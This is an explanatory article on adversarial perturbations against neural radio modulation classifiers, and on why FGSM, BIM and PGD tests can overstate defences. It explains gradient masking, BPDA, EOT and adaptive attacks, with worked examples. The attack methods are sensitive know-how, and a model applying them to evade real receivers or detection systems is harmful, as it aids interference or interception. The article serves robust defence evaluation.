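# Why defences against adversarial radio signals can look stronger in white-box tests than they are

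## How does a radio receiver recognise signals with a neural network, and how is it attacked?

Automatic modulation classification (AMC) is the task of identifying, from a received radio signal alone, the scheme the transmitter used to put data onto the wave. Neural networks are now commonly used for this task, but, as with networks that classify images, a small, deliberately designed change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, can make them give a wrong answer. Engineers have proposed many defences and test most of them by running three standard attacks on stored signals. The conclusions that can be drawn from such a test depend a good deal on who the attacker is assumed to be and how that attacker uses the knowledge they are given.

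### From radio wave to label

To send data, a transmitter varies the amplitude, frequency or phase of a radio wave called the carrier. The pattern of variation is the modulation. In QPSK (quadrature phase-shift keying), the transmitter shifts the wave to one of four phases, and each shift, or symbol, stands for two bits. 8PSK uses eight phases. QAM16 varies both amplitude and phase, giving sixteen combinations, or four bits per symbol. In *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list frequency-shift keying in Bluetooth, phase-shift keying in wifi and satellite links, and QAM in 4G and 5G phones.

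Automatic modulation classification (AMC) is for receivers that don't already know which scheme a signal uses, as a phone does on its own network. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, considered its use in dynamic spectrum access, where radios share frequencies and must therefore tell a nearby broadcaster from a radar or a data link. AMC also helps regulators trace interference, and it helps "cognitive" radios, which adjust their own settings to their surroundings. Another use is interception, which Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, divide into four steps: tune to the right frequency, detect a signal, extract its features, and use them to turn the signal back into bits. Identifying the modulation is part of the third step. An interceptor who gets it wrong is unlikely to recover the bits and cannot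 choose a jamming signal suited to the scheme.

The classifier takes a list of I/Q samples as input. A digital receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves at the carrier frequency and records, at each instant, how much of each it contains. These two numbers are the in-phase part (I) and the quadrature part (Q). PySDR's *IQ Sampling* explains that "quadrature" means the two waves are 90 degrees out of phase. When the pair is plotted as a point on a plane, its distance from the centre is the signal's amplitude and its angle is the phase. Clean QPSK produces four clusters of points. Noise spreads the clusters out, and a small frequency mismatch between the transmitter and receiver makes the whole plot rotate.

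A typical network in this field takes in 128 such pairs, or 256 numbers. At the sampling rate that O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy assumed, about a million samples a second, this covers 128 microseconds of signal and about 8 to 16 symbols. Older methods reduced the samples to statistics that experts had chosen. For example, the baseline in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017) reduced 1,024 samples to 28 numbers and used an ensemble of decision trees to pick the label. The 2016 network instead works on the raw samples. Two convolutional layers slide short filters along them, and two further layers combine the results into one score for each of 11 modulations. The network picks the modulation with the highest score. Training gradually adjusts the filters to lower the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct label. An attacker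 can use the same loss by adjusting the signal to raise it.

The classifier's accuracy depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the signal's power divided by the noise's, expressed in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger, and at −10 dB it is ten times weaker. In noisy conditions, O'Shea and colleagues' best network matched the accuracy of the expert-feature methods on signals 2.5 to 5 dB weaker. It still made some errors at 18 dB, because a short stretch of 8PSK may happen to use only phases that QPSK also has, and an analogue voice transmission is just a carrier during a pause in speech. Since the classifier falls short of 100% even without an attack, the damage from an attack has to be measured against its accuracy without one.

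### The two datasets

Most published AMC results use two public datasets. O'Shea and West (2016) describe the first in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. They fed a podcast episode to the analogue modulators and the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all bits were equally likely, to the digital ones. They then passed the signals through a simulated channel with noise, fading and clock drift, and scaled each example to the same energy. The commonly used version, RML2016.10a, has 220,000 examples of 128 samples each: 1,000 for every combination of 11 modulations (eight digital, three analogue) and 20 SNR levels from −20 to 18 dB.

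RadioML 2018.01A is larger and harder than the 2016 collection, with 24 modulations, more than 2.5 million examples of 1,024 samples each, and SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. Several of its classes, such as QAM128 and QAM256, are difficult to tell apart in so short a window. DeepSig, the company that distributes both collections, describes the 2016 data as synthetic and the 2018 data as a mixture of simulated channel effects and over-the-air recordings. O'Shea and colleagues made the recordings by sending signals across a laboratory between two software-defined radios (radios that process signals mostly in software), over what they called a "relatively benign" indoor channel.

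DeepSig now offers its old datasets for historical and educational use and recommends that researchers build new ones from real data, but researchers still use the old ones. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) uses both. Shared datasets make results easy to compare. However, an attack on either dataset adds the perturbation to a stored signal in software, so the perturbation is never transmitted by radio, even when the original signal was sent across a room.

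### Perturbations and their power

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) gave what appears to be one of the earliest demonstrations of an adversarial attack on AMC. The target was VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network published with RML2016.10a. In the paper's model, the attacker adds a perturbation **r** to the signal **x** that the receiver should get, so the receiver gets **x** + **r** instead. The perturbation's power has to be limited, because otherwise the attacker could simply drown out the signal. Sadeghi and Larsson proposed expressing this limit as the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which is the perturbation's power divided by the noise's. They considered a perturbation more or less imperceptible when its PNR is at most 0 dB, because it is then no stronger than the noise already present.

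In decibels, the perturbation's power relative to the signal is PNR minus SNR. For example, at an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −10 dB, the signal has ten times the power of the noise and the noise has ten times the power of the perturbation, so the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power.

An attack program needs a length, though, since it works on a vector of 256 numbers. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, derive the conversion. The stored vector contains both signal and noise, so its total power is (SNR + 1) times the noise power. The noise power is therefore the total divided by SNR + 1, and the perturbation may have PNR times that. Length goes with the square root of power, which gives

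ε = √( PNR · ‖**x**‖² / (SNR + 1) )

where ε is the permitted length of the perturbation, ‖**x**‖ the length of the received vector, and both ratios are plain numbers and not decibels. For the example, PNR is 0.1 and SNR is 10, so ε is √(0.1/11), or about 9.5% of the received vector's length. One per cent of the power sounds like nothing; nearly a tenth of the length is less negligible. At a PNR of 0 dB the figure is √(1/11), about 30%.

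The same PNR can also mean very different things at different noise levels, as the formula shows when other values go in:

| SNR | PNR | Perturbation power, as a share of signal power | Perturbation length, as a share of the received vector's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | −10 dB | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 dB | 0 dB | 10% | 30% |
| 18 dB | 0 dB | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 0 dB | 0 dB | 100% | 71% |

In the last row, the "imperceptible" perturbation is as strong as the signal. Readers can learn little from a claim that a defence works up to a given PNR unless the SNR is also reported.

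Sadeghi and Larsson's first attack was tailored to each signal. For every possible wrong label, they computed the direction in which changing the input would favour that label fastest, then searched for the shortest step in that direction that changed the network's answer. They used the label that needed the shortest step. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, the network misclassified every signal at all three SNRs they tried. Accuracy fell markedly even with perturbations ten or more times weaker than that.

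This attack requires knowing the exact received signal, aligning the perturbation with it sample by sample, and having the network's weights. Hameed and colleagues later called such a scheme an oracle, because an attacker cannot know the noise at someone else's receiver in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson had already acknowledged this and then relaxed all three assumptions. They collected the damaging directions for a random set of signals, extracted the direction these had most in common (the first principal component), and used it as one fixed perturbation for every signal. At a tenth of the signal's power, it halved accuracy, doing far more damage than random noise of equal power. A version computed on a quite different substitute network and shifted randomly in time worked nearly as well. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019)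 found that perturbations designed against one neural network also lowered the accuracy of decision trees, support vector machines and other conventional classifiers.

Sadeghi and Larsson's results, all from simulation, show that VT-CNN2 is fragile. Their model assumes that the perturbation reaches the receiver exactly as the attacker computed it, so the results don't measure how much of the damage would remain in a real transmission.

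### Who adds the perturbation

One party that might want to fool a modulation classifier is a transmitter hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper. Zhang and colleagues describe a battlefield where enemy units exchange data by radio while allied forces listen in and use automatic modulation classification (AMC) to identify the scheme. The enemy transmitter adds a perturbation to its own signal, so the allied eavesdropper needs a robust classifier. Hameed and colleagues study the same arrangement, but treat the eavesdropper as the intruder and the perturbation as the defence. In this literature, "attacker" means whoever adds the perturbation.

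The other attacker is a third party who transmits a perturbation from a separate device to make a legitimate receiver misclassify the signal it receives.

A transmitter hiding from an intruder controls its own signal, so it can align the perturbation with the data. But the perturbation also acts as noise for the intended receiver. Hameed and colleagues therefore judge success by both the intruder's accuracy and the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong. They consider a third-party attacker's problem much easier because it has no intended receiver to protect. However, the third party's perturbation travels by a different path from the signal, and the attacker has to align the two without controlling the signal's timing.

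*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) sorts attacks by where they start: direct access to the classifier's input, a transmission synchronised with the signal, or an unsynchronised transmission from a separate device. Tests on stored files assume direct access, the most favourable position for an attacker, which hardly anyone outside a laboratory has.

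### What the defender does, and what the attacker knows

Defences fall into four groups. Detection adds a component that flags suspicious signals, so that the receiver can treat their labels as unreliable. Signal cleaning filters or transforms the input before classification to try to remove the perturbation. Adversarial training, used in *SafeAMC* (2021), adds perturbed signals with their correct labels to the training data. Certified methods aim to prove mathematically that no perturbation below a stated size can change the label.

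To test an attack on any of these, a tester has to decide how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries to the model or train a substitute for it, as Sadeghi and Larsson did. Definitions of white-box vary, however. Sadeghi and Larsson define it as full knowledge of the classifier, and Usama and colleagues as perfect knowledge of the "victim model", while Zhang and colleagues include the whole system and its defence. These definitions are equivalent for an undefended network. When a detector or filter is added, an attack can be white-box under the narrower definitions while ignoring the defence being tested. The stricter definition, which includes knowledge of the whole defence, is the useful one for judging defences.

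An attacker can also know about a defence without using that knowledge. In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the undefended classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. If the defence is a detector, an oblivious attacker looks only for a perturbation that changes the label, while an adaptive attacker looks for one that also avoids detection and may well end up with a different perturbation. Zhang and colleagues took a step towards adaptive attacks when they tested their own detector, adding its loss to the quantity that each of their attacks is designed to increase.

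Giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence, as white-box testing does, is the right way to look for the worst case. A proper adaptive attack is usually white-box too, since its designer needs the details of the defence to get round it. The weakness comes from running standard attacks without adapting them to the defence. The three standard attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD, all follow the gradient of a loss, FGSM in a single step and the other two in many small ones. If a tester gives the attacker every weight of the classifier and every detail of the detector, but runs these attacks with their usual loss and settings, most of that knowledge goes unused.

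## What do FGSM, BIM and PGD tests show, and what can they miss?

FGSM, BIM and PGD all adjust the signal to raise the classifier's loss. They differ in how many steps they take and where they start, and any of them can miss a damaging perturbation.

### The three attacks, step by step

Let **x** be the received signal, y its correct label and J the classifier's loss. The gradient **g** lists the slope of J for each number in **x**, meaning how fast the loss rises as that number increases. For a small perturbation **r**,

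J(**x** + **r**, y) ≈ J(**x**, y) + **g** · **r**

where **g** · **r** multiplies each slope by the matching change and adds up the results. An attacker who relies on this approximation needs the **r** that makes **g** · **r** as large as possible within the perturbation limit ε.

If the tester limits the change to each individual number (an l∞, or "l-infinity", limit), the best choice is to move every number by the full ε, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

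**x**_adv = **x** + ε · sign(**g**)

If the tester instead limits the length of the whole perturbation (an l2 limit), the best choice is to move along the gradient itself. This is the fast gradient method, FGM:

**x**_adv = **x** + ε · **g** / ‖**g**‖₂

For example, suppose a signal has two numbers, with slopes 3 and −4, and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes the numbers by +0.1 and −0.1. FGM changes them by +0.06 and −0.08, because the gradient has length 5 and the attack scales it down to 0.1. FGSM's perturbation is longer, at 0.14, so the same ε allows a stronger attack under l∞ than under l2. The gap grows with the size of the input. In a signal of 256 numbers, changing each by ε gives a perturbation of length 16ε. Radio testers have a good reason to prefer l2, because limiting a perturbation's length also limits its power.

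The approximation is reliable only close to **x**. Further away the slopes change, and a single long step may end somewhere unhelpful. The basic iterative method, BIM, therefore takes a short step of size η, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

**x**ₜ₊₁ = P(**x**ₜ + η · sign(**g**ₜ))

The P in PGD stands for projection, which brings the signal back within the limit if a step takes it past. Under l∞, projection clips each number's total change to between −ε and +ε. In the l2 form, the step is η · **g**ₜ / ‖**g**ₜ‖₂, and projection scales the perturbation down to length ε if it is longer.

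Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same update but usually starts from a random point within the limit instead of from **x**. It is called "descent" because researchers often write it as minimising the negative of the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made it the basis of a training method as well as a test. Some papers use the names BIM and PGD interchangeably.

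In 2019 Usama and colleagues observed that most published attacks on modulation classifiers had used FGSM, which its inventors designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation. Later radio papers often use other attacks as well. For example, *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label rather than one that maximises the loss within a fixed limit on its size.

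### Why the result is an upper bound

A classifier's true worst-case accuracy is the share of test signals that keep their correct label under every perturbation within the limit. A gradient attack can't measure this, because it tries only a few of the infinitely many possible perturbations. If it succeeds, anyone can check the perturbation it found, but a damaging perturbation may still exist if it fails. The accuracy that remains under an attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while a critic needs to find only one that does.

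Running several attacks helps only if the tester combines the results signal by signal. Suppose that FGSM, BIM and PGD leave 70%, 68% and 65% of 1,000 signals correctly classified. Reporting the lowest figure, 65%, can overstate the defence's robustness, because the attacks may fool different signals. They fooled 300, 320 and 350 signals respectively, so the number vulnerable to at least one attack could be anywhere from 350, if they overlap completely, to 970, if they don't overlap at all. Suppose the tester checks each signal and finds that 450 fell to at least one attack. An attacker can pick whichever attack works on each signal, so the per-signal worst-case accuracy is 55%, ten percentage points below the lowest single-attack figure.

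Athalye and colleagues recommend this way of counting. It still gives only an upper bound, because a fourth attack might fool signals that survived the other three.

Robust accuracy measured with FGSM, BIM or PGD is an upper bound, and it can be far above the true value. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a fixed set of four attacks, two of them improved forms of PGD, on more than 50 image classifiers from recent papers. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. They list badly tuned attack settings and gradient masking among the frequent causes.

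### Settings that weaken a test

Step count and step size together limit how far an attack can move. An attack that starts at **x** and takes 10 steps of ε/100 can cover at most a tenth of the permitted distance, so its failure is little evidence of how the defence handles perturbations near the limit. Steps that are too long make the attack jump back and forth over the places where the loss is highest. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, adjusts the step size as it runs. As *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) describes it, the first step has size 2ε, and at preset checkpoints the attack halves the step size if too few of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint.

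*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much these choices can matter. It re-examined an ensemble of image classifiers whose designers had reported 48% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The defence and the permitted perturbation stayed the same in every test. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and making three attempts per image, at 250 steps each, reduced it to 7%. The last few images resisted PGD but not an attack that starts from a heavily perturbed, misclassified image and works back towards the original. Repeating that attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

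Restarts matter because the loss may have many separate peaks. An attack from a single starting point climbs the nearest peak, which may be too low to change the label, while attacks from several random points explore more of the permitted region. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for testers, reports that at least 10 random starting points have proved effective. Adding more steps does not replace restarts. For an image classifier in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), 100 steps from a single start lowered the measured accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 images, so sampling may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

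A saturated loss is harder to notice. The softmax function turns the classifier's scores into probabilities, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of how the loss changes with the scores and how the scores change with the signal. The loss changes with each wrong label's score at a rate proportional to that label's probability, and with the correct label's score at a rate proportional to one minus its probability. When the network is almost certain of the correct label, all these rates are close to zero.

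Suppose a classifier has two labels and the correct one leads by 5 points. The wrong label's probability is then about 0.7%, which is large enough for the attack to use. With a lead of 20 points it is about two in a billion, and with a lead of 110 it is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores it as zero. The attack then can't work out how to change the signal, even if a tiny change would reverse the scores.

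Multiplying all the scores by a suitable positive constant can restore the gradient without changing their order, and therefore the label. With a constant of 0.05, the lead of 110 becomes 5.5 and the gradient returns. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tried this on binary networks, which store each weight as +1 or −1 to save memory and computation. On CIFAR-10, a binary version of a standard network, VGG-16, kept 78% accuracy under ordinary PGD from one random start and 59% with 20 restarts. With the scores rescaled, PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.01%. The same network with ordinary weights fell to 0.04% under PGD without rescaling, so the binary network had only looked more robust.

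Rescaling does not always make an attack much stronger. When Gupta and Ajanthan tried it on an ordinary adversarially trained network, accuracy fell only from 48.7% to 47.2%. A poorly chosen constant, 0.1 for every image, made the attack considerably weaker, leaving accuracy at 61.3%.

### Gradient masking

The binary VGG-16 is an example of gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the model's gradients don't lead an attacker to them. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that masking can be intentional or accidental, and that masked models often remain vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that a slight change to a gradient attack may also be enough to defeat a masked model.

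Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They distinguish three forms: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence includes an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. For example, a receiver might round every I and Q value to the nearest 0.1 before classification. Suppose one value is 0.52, an attacker can change it by up to 0.05, and the classifier gives the right label for 0.5 but a wrong one for 0.6. Raising the value to 0.56 fools the receiver, because 0.56 rounds to 0.6.

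PGD started at 0.52 will not find this. The rounding function is a staircase, so its slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Suppose the classifier's loss has a slope of 2 at the rounded value, 0.5. The chain rule multiplies this by the slope of the rounding function, so the gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. Each update therefore adds η · sign(0) = 0, and the attack stays at 0.52 however many steps it takes.

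A common check is to run PGD for more steps and see whether accuracy falls further. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), for example, compares PGD at 100 and 1,000 steps and finds only a marginal drop in accuracy. This is a sensible test of whether 100 steps are enough, but it can't rule out gradient masking by itself, since an attack that makes no progress also gives stable results.

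Athalye and colleagues get around the staircase with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which calculates the loss for the current signal, and a backward pass, which multiplies the slopes together from the output back to the input. BPDA keeps the real rounding in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves much like it. The simplest replacement is "output equals input", which has a slope of 1.

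In the example, the gradient is now 2 × 1 = 2, so the attack increases the value. With a step size of 0.02, the value goes from 0.52 to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, so the loss doesn't change. The approximate gradient is still positive, so the next step raises the value to 0.56. That rounds to 0.6, and the receiver gives the wrong label. The attack therefore succeeds against the real defence, including its rounding, even though the gradient is only approximate.

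BPDA should keep the real operation in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because it was optimising against a different system from the one being tested. BPDA also usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because the gradient it uses at each step is slightly inaccurate.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network. If an attacker computes the gradient for only one random draw, the resulting perturbation may not work on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works on average. For a random transformation t, the attacker increases the average of J(t(**x**), y) over many draws of t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker samples several transformations, computes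 a gradient for each, and averages the gradients. Attackers also use EOT to cope with unpredictable radio channels.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack one image defence that resized each picture at random and padded it with a random border. The defence's designers had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

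Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* explains that a randomised classifier will eventually misclassify a clean image by chance if it sees it often enough. A tester who runs many restarts and counts any single failure could therefore credit the attack with errors it didn't cause. The paper avoids this by fixing the random draws during each attack.

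Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations before classification. The backward pass multiplies the slopes along the chain, so fifty slopes of 0.5 give less than a millionth of a billionth, and fifty slopes of 1.5 give more than 600 million. Neither result helps the attacker choose a step. BPDA can help by skipping the chain in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues also suggest reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among inputs that the defence would leave unchanged, so the attack never needs the slope of the chain.

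### The 2018 case study

To find out how common these problems were, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of it. They attacked each defence under the conditions set in its own paper, including the perturbation limit, so that no designer could call the attack unfair.

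| Defence | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Random pruning of neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
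| PixelDefend (cleans the image) | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (cleans the image) | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The limits also differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defences. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues consider six of these completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly broken.

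Thermometer encoding resembles the rounding example. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Because this has no useful slope, the designers invented an attack to test it. Under that attack, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy and the encoding with adversarial training kept 80%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, which reduced these accuracies to 0% and 30%. The combined defence was weaker than adversarial training alone, probably because the designers had trained it against their weaker attack.

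Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it obfuscates gradients, and their attacks did not push its accuracy below the published claims. This is better evidence than the other designers had, because the attackers were independent and tried hard to break the defence. But 47% is still an upper bound on accuracy under attack, as are the figures for the other defences.

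The study covers image defences at one conference, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of how many radio defences would fail. But the mechanisms don't depend on images, so a receiver that rounds its samples, randomises them or cleans them over many iterations can have the same gradient problems.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that suggest masking. A tester can look for all of them without knowing what is wrong with the gradients.

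- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to correct its course, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more, so the extra knowledge must be misleading.
- An attack with no perturbation limit doesn't bring accuracy down to 0%. Without a limit, an attacker could simply replace the signal with one of another class.
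- Random search finds damaging perturbations where the gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points.
- A much larger perturbation limit doesn't make the attack much more successful.

One of these signs had already appeared in the published tests of thermometer encoding. Perturbations computed on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

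The absence of a sign is weaker evidence, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case. In Gupta and Ajanthan's checks on a binary ResNet-18, another standard image network, more steps didn't improve the attack, and a black-box attack beat the white-box one. But a larger limit did increase the damage, as it would in a sound test, so a tester who had run only that check would have missed the problem. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute the increase to PGD's random start, which grows with the limit and can do damage without help from gradients.

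### A binarised radio classifier

Binary networks appeal to radio engineers because they fit on small, low-power receivers. *Binarized ResNet* (Sadhukhan, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) introduced one for AMC, RBLResNet, and also presented it as a defence. On RadioML 2018.01A, at SNRs of 0 dB and above, RBLResNet kept 73.9% accuracy under FGSM and 78.7% under PGD, compared with 67.8% and 77.8% for the same design with ordinary weights. The paper's best ensemble, which first sorts a signal into one of three modulation groups and then identifies the modulation within that group, kept 87.3% and 88.0%.

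Some of this robustness could come from gradient masking. Sadhukhan and colleagues argue that binary networks are inherently robust, citing *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017). One reason they take from that paper is that binary networks are harder to train and therefore harder to attack with iterative methods. That is a poor reason for confidence, because gradient masking also makes damaging perturbations harder for an attacker to find.

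Galloway and colleagues suspected two kinds of masking in plain binary networks: scores so large that they saturate the loss, and gradients that change erratically. Their results on handwritten digits also show the black-box warning sign. White-box FGSM left plain binary networks with 59–78% accuracy, depending on the network's size, while perturbations from a substitute model left them with only 39–55%. When they added a small scaling factor inside the network, white-box FGSM left 11–16% and the substitute's perturbations 51–56%, so the white-box attack did more damage, as is normal. They concluded that binarisation had not substantially improved robustness to single-step attacks such as FGSM.

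Sadhukhan and colleagues tested 13 radio networks, and in 12 of them PGD left more accuracy than FGSM did. This is a warning sign, because PGD is normally the stronger attack. Binarisation can't fully explain the result, since three of the 12 networks have ordinary weights, but the attack settings may. FGSM used a perturbation limit of 0.01. For PGD, the paper gives a step size of 0.005 and a value of 10 for the symbol that marks the limit in its formula. A limit of 10 would be a thousand times FGSM's and would make little sense given such high accuracy, so 10 may be the number of steps, in which case PGD's actual limit is unclear. If that limit was smaller than FGSM's, PGD left more accuracy because it was run as a weaker attack.

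Some features of RBLResNet are evidence against gradient masking. Its first and last layers have ordinary weights, and the last layer's input is normalised, so the network's scores need not be unusually large. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in binary ImageNet classifiers with ordinary first and last layers and extra scaling factors in between, and standard attacks broke those classifiers completely. The sign function that turns RBLResNet's weights and activations into ±1 is flat except for a jump at zero, but the network's training already replaces its slope with an approximation much like BPDA's. An attack that uses the same approximation would have a gradient to follow.

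Sadhukhan and colleagues also estimated how sharply each network's output can change in response to a small change in the input. They got 3.10 for RBLResNet and 7.47 for the version with ordinary weights, and a lower value should mean a more robust network. But they searched for the sharpest change by following gradients for 10 steps. Masking would therefore make this estimate too low as well, so it isn't an independent check.

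The ensemble results have a separate weakness. Sadhukhan and colleagues computed each perturbation against one member of the ensemble and then gave the perturbed signal to all of them, because a single receiver passes the same signal to every member. An attacker with full knowledge could still compute one perturbation against all the members together. The 87.3% figure therefore measures how well a perturbation aimed at one network carries over to a group, and it may be well above what the ensemble would keep under a strict white-box attack.

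Masking could therefore account for part of RBLResNet's advantage, but this evidence doesn't show that it does. Three more runs would largely settle the question: PGD at FGSM's limit with more steps and restarts, PGD with rescaled scores, and a transfer attack computed on the version with ordinary weights. If the transferred perturbations did more damage than PGD run directly on RBLResNet, masking would be the likely explanation.

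## What is an adaptive attack, and what happens to defences that face one?

An adaptive attack starts from a guess about what a defence's robustness depends on. The three extra runs that would help settle the question about RBLResNet all start similarly, from a guess about why PGD did less damage than expected. An adaptive attack usually uses familiar tools such as PGD, BPDA and EOT. Its designer mainly has to decide what quantity the attack should maximise and, when it fails, find out why.

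### How to build one

The most detailed guide to the process is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry. For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues first read its paper for reasons it might fail, then read its code. They often found the code more useful than the theory behind it, because an attacker has to defeat the program that actually runs.

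For example, one image defence combined many small classifiers, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy even when an attacker could change every pixel by half the full brightness range. That can't be right, since such an attacker could turn every picture into the same plain grey. The figure was wrong because the code passed the classifiers' outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that should have cancelled out, but rounding errors ruined the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and attacked the simplified defence.

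The next step is to choose a loss, and it's easy to choose a bad one. Suppose a receiver passes each signal to three classifiers and reports the label that most of them choose. To make it report 8PSK for a QPSK signal, an attacker needs two of the three to choose 8PSK. Let a classifier's margin be its score for 8PSK minus its highest score for any other label, so a positive margin means that it chooses 8PSK. The obvious attack raises the average of the three margins. Now compare two perturbations:

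| Perturbation | The three margins | Average margin | Second-highest margin | Receiver reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, −1, −1 | 2.3 | −1 | QPSK |
| B | 1, 1, −5 | −1 | 1 | 8PSK |

An attack that maximises the average would select A, which fails, over B, which works. Maximising the second-highest margin is better because that margin is positive exactly when at least two classifiers output 8PSK. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss like this consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if it finds the maximum. The attacker then repeats the search for each of the other wrong labels and keeps whichever perturbation works.

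After choosing the loss, the attacker needs a way to maximise it. PGD is the natural first choice if the whole defence has usable gradients. If it doesn't, the attacker can use BPDA or a black-box method that only compares outputs.

The first attempt often fails, and the attacker has to find out why. The attacker checks whether the loss rises steadily or jumps about, whether the attack succeeds with no perturbation limit, and whether it can beat the classifier without the rest of the defence. The attacker then uses the results to choose a new loss or optimiser and tries again.

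An adaptive attack doesn't have to be elaborate. EMPIR, one of the defences in the study, takes a majority vote among three image classifiers, two of which store their numbers at very low precision. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the simple average of the three classifiers' probabilities, although they knew this loss was inconsistent. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they didn't try a better loss. EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit about three times as large.

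### Thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues applied this process to thirteen defences published at three leading machine learning conferences, and circumvented all of them. They chose defences based on a variety of ideas, before knowing whether the attacks would work, and assumed the same kind of attacker as each paper had. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

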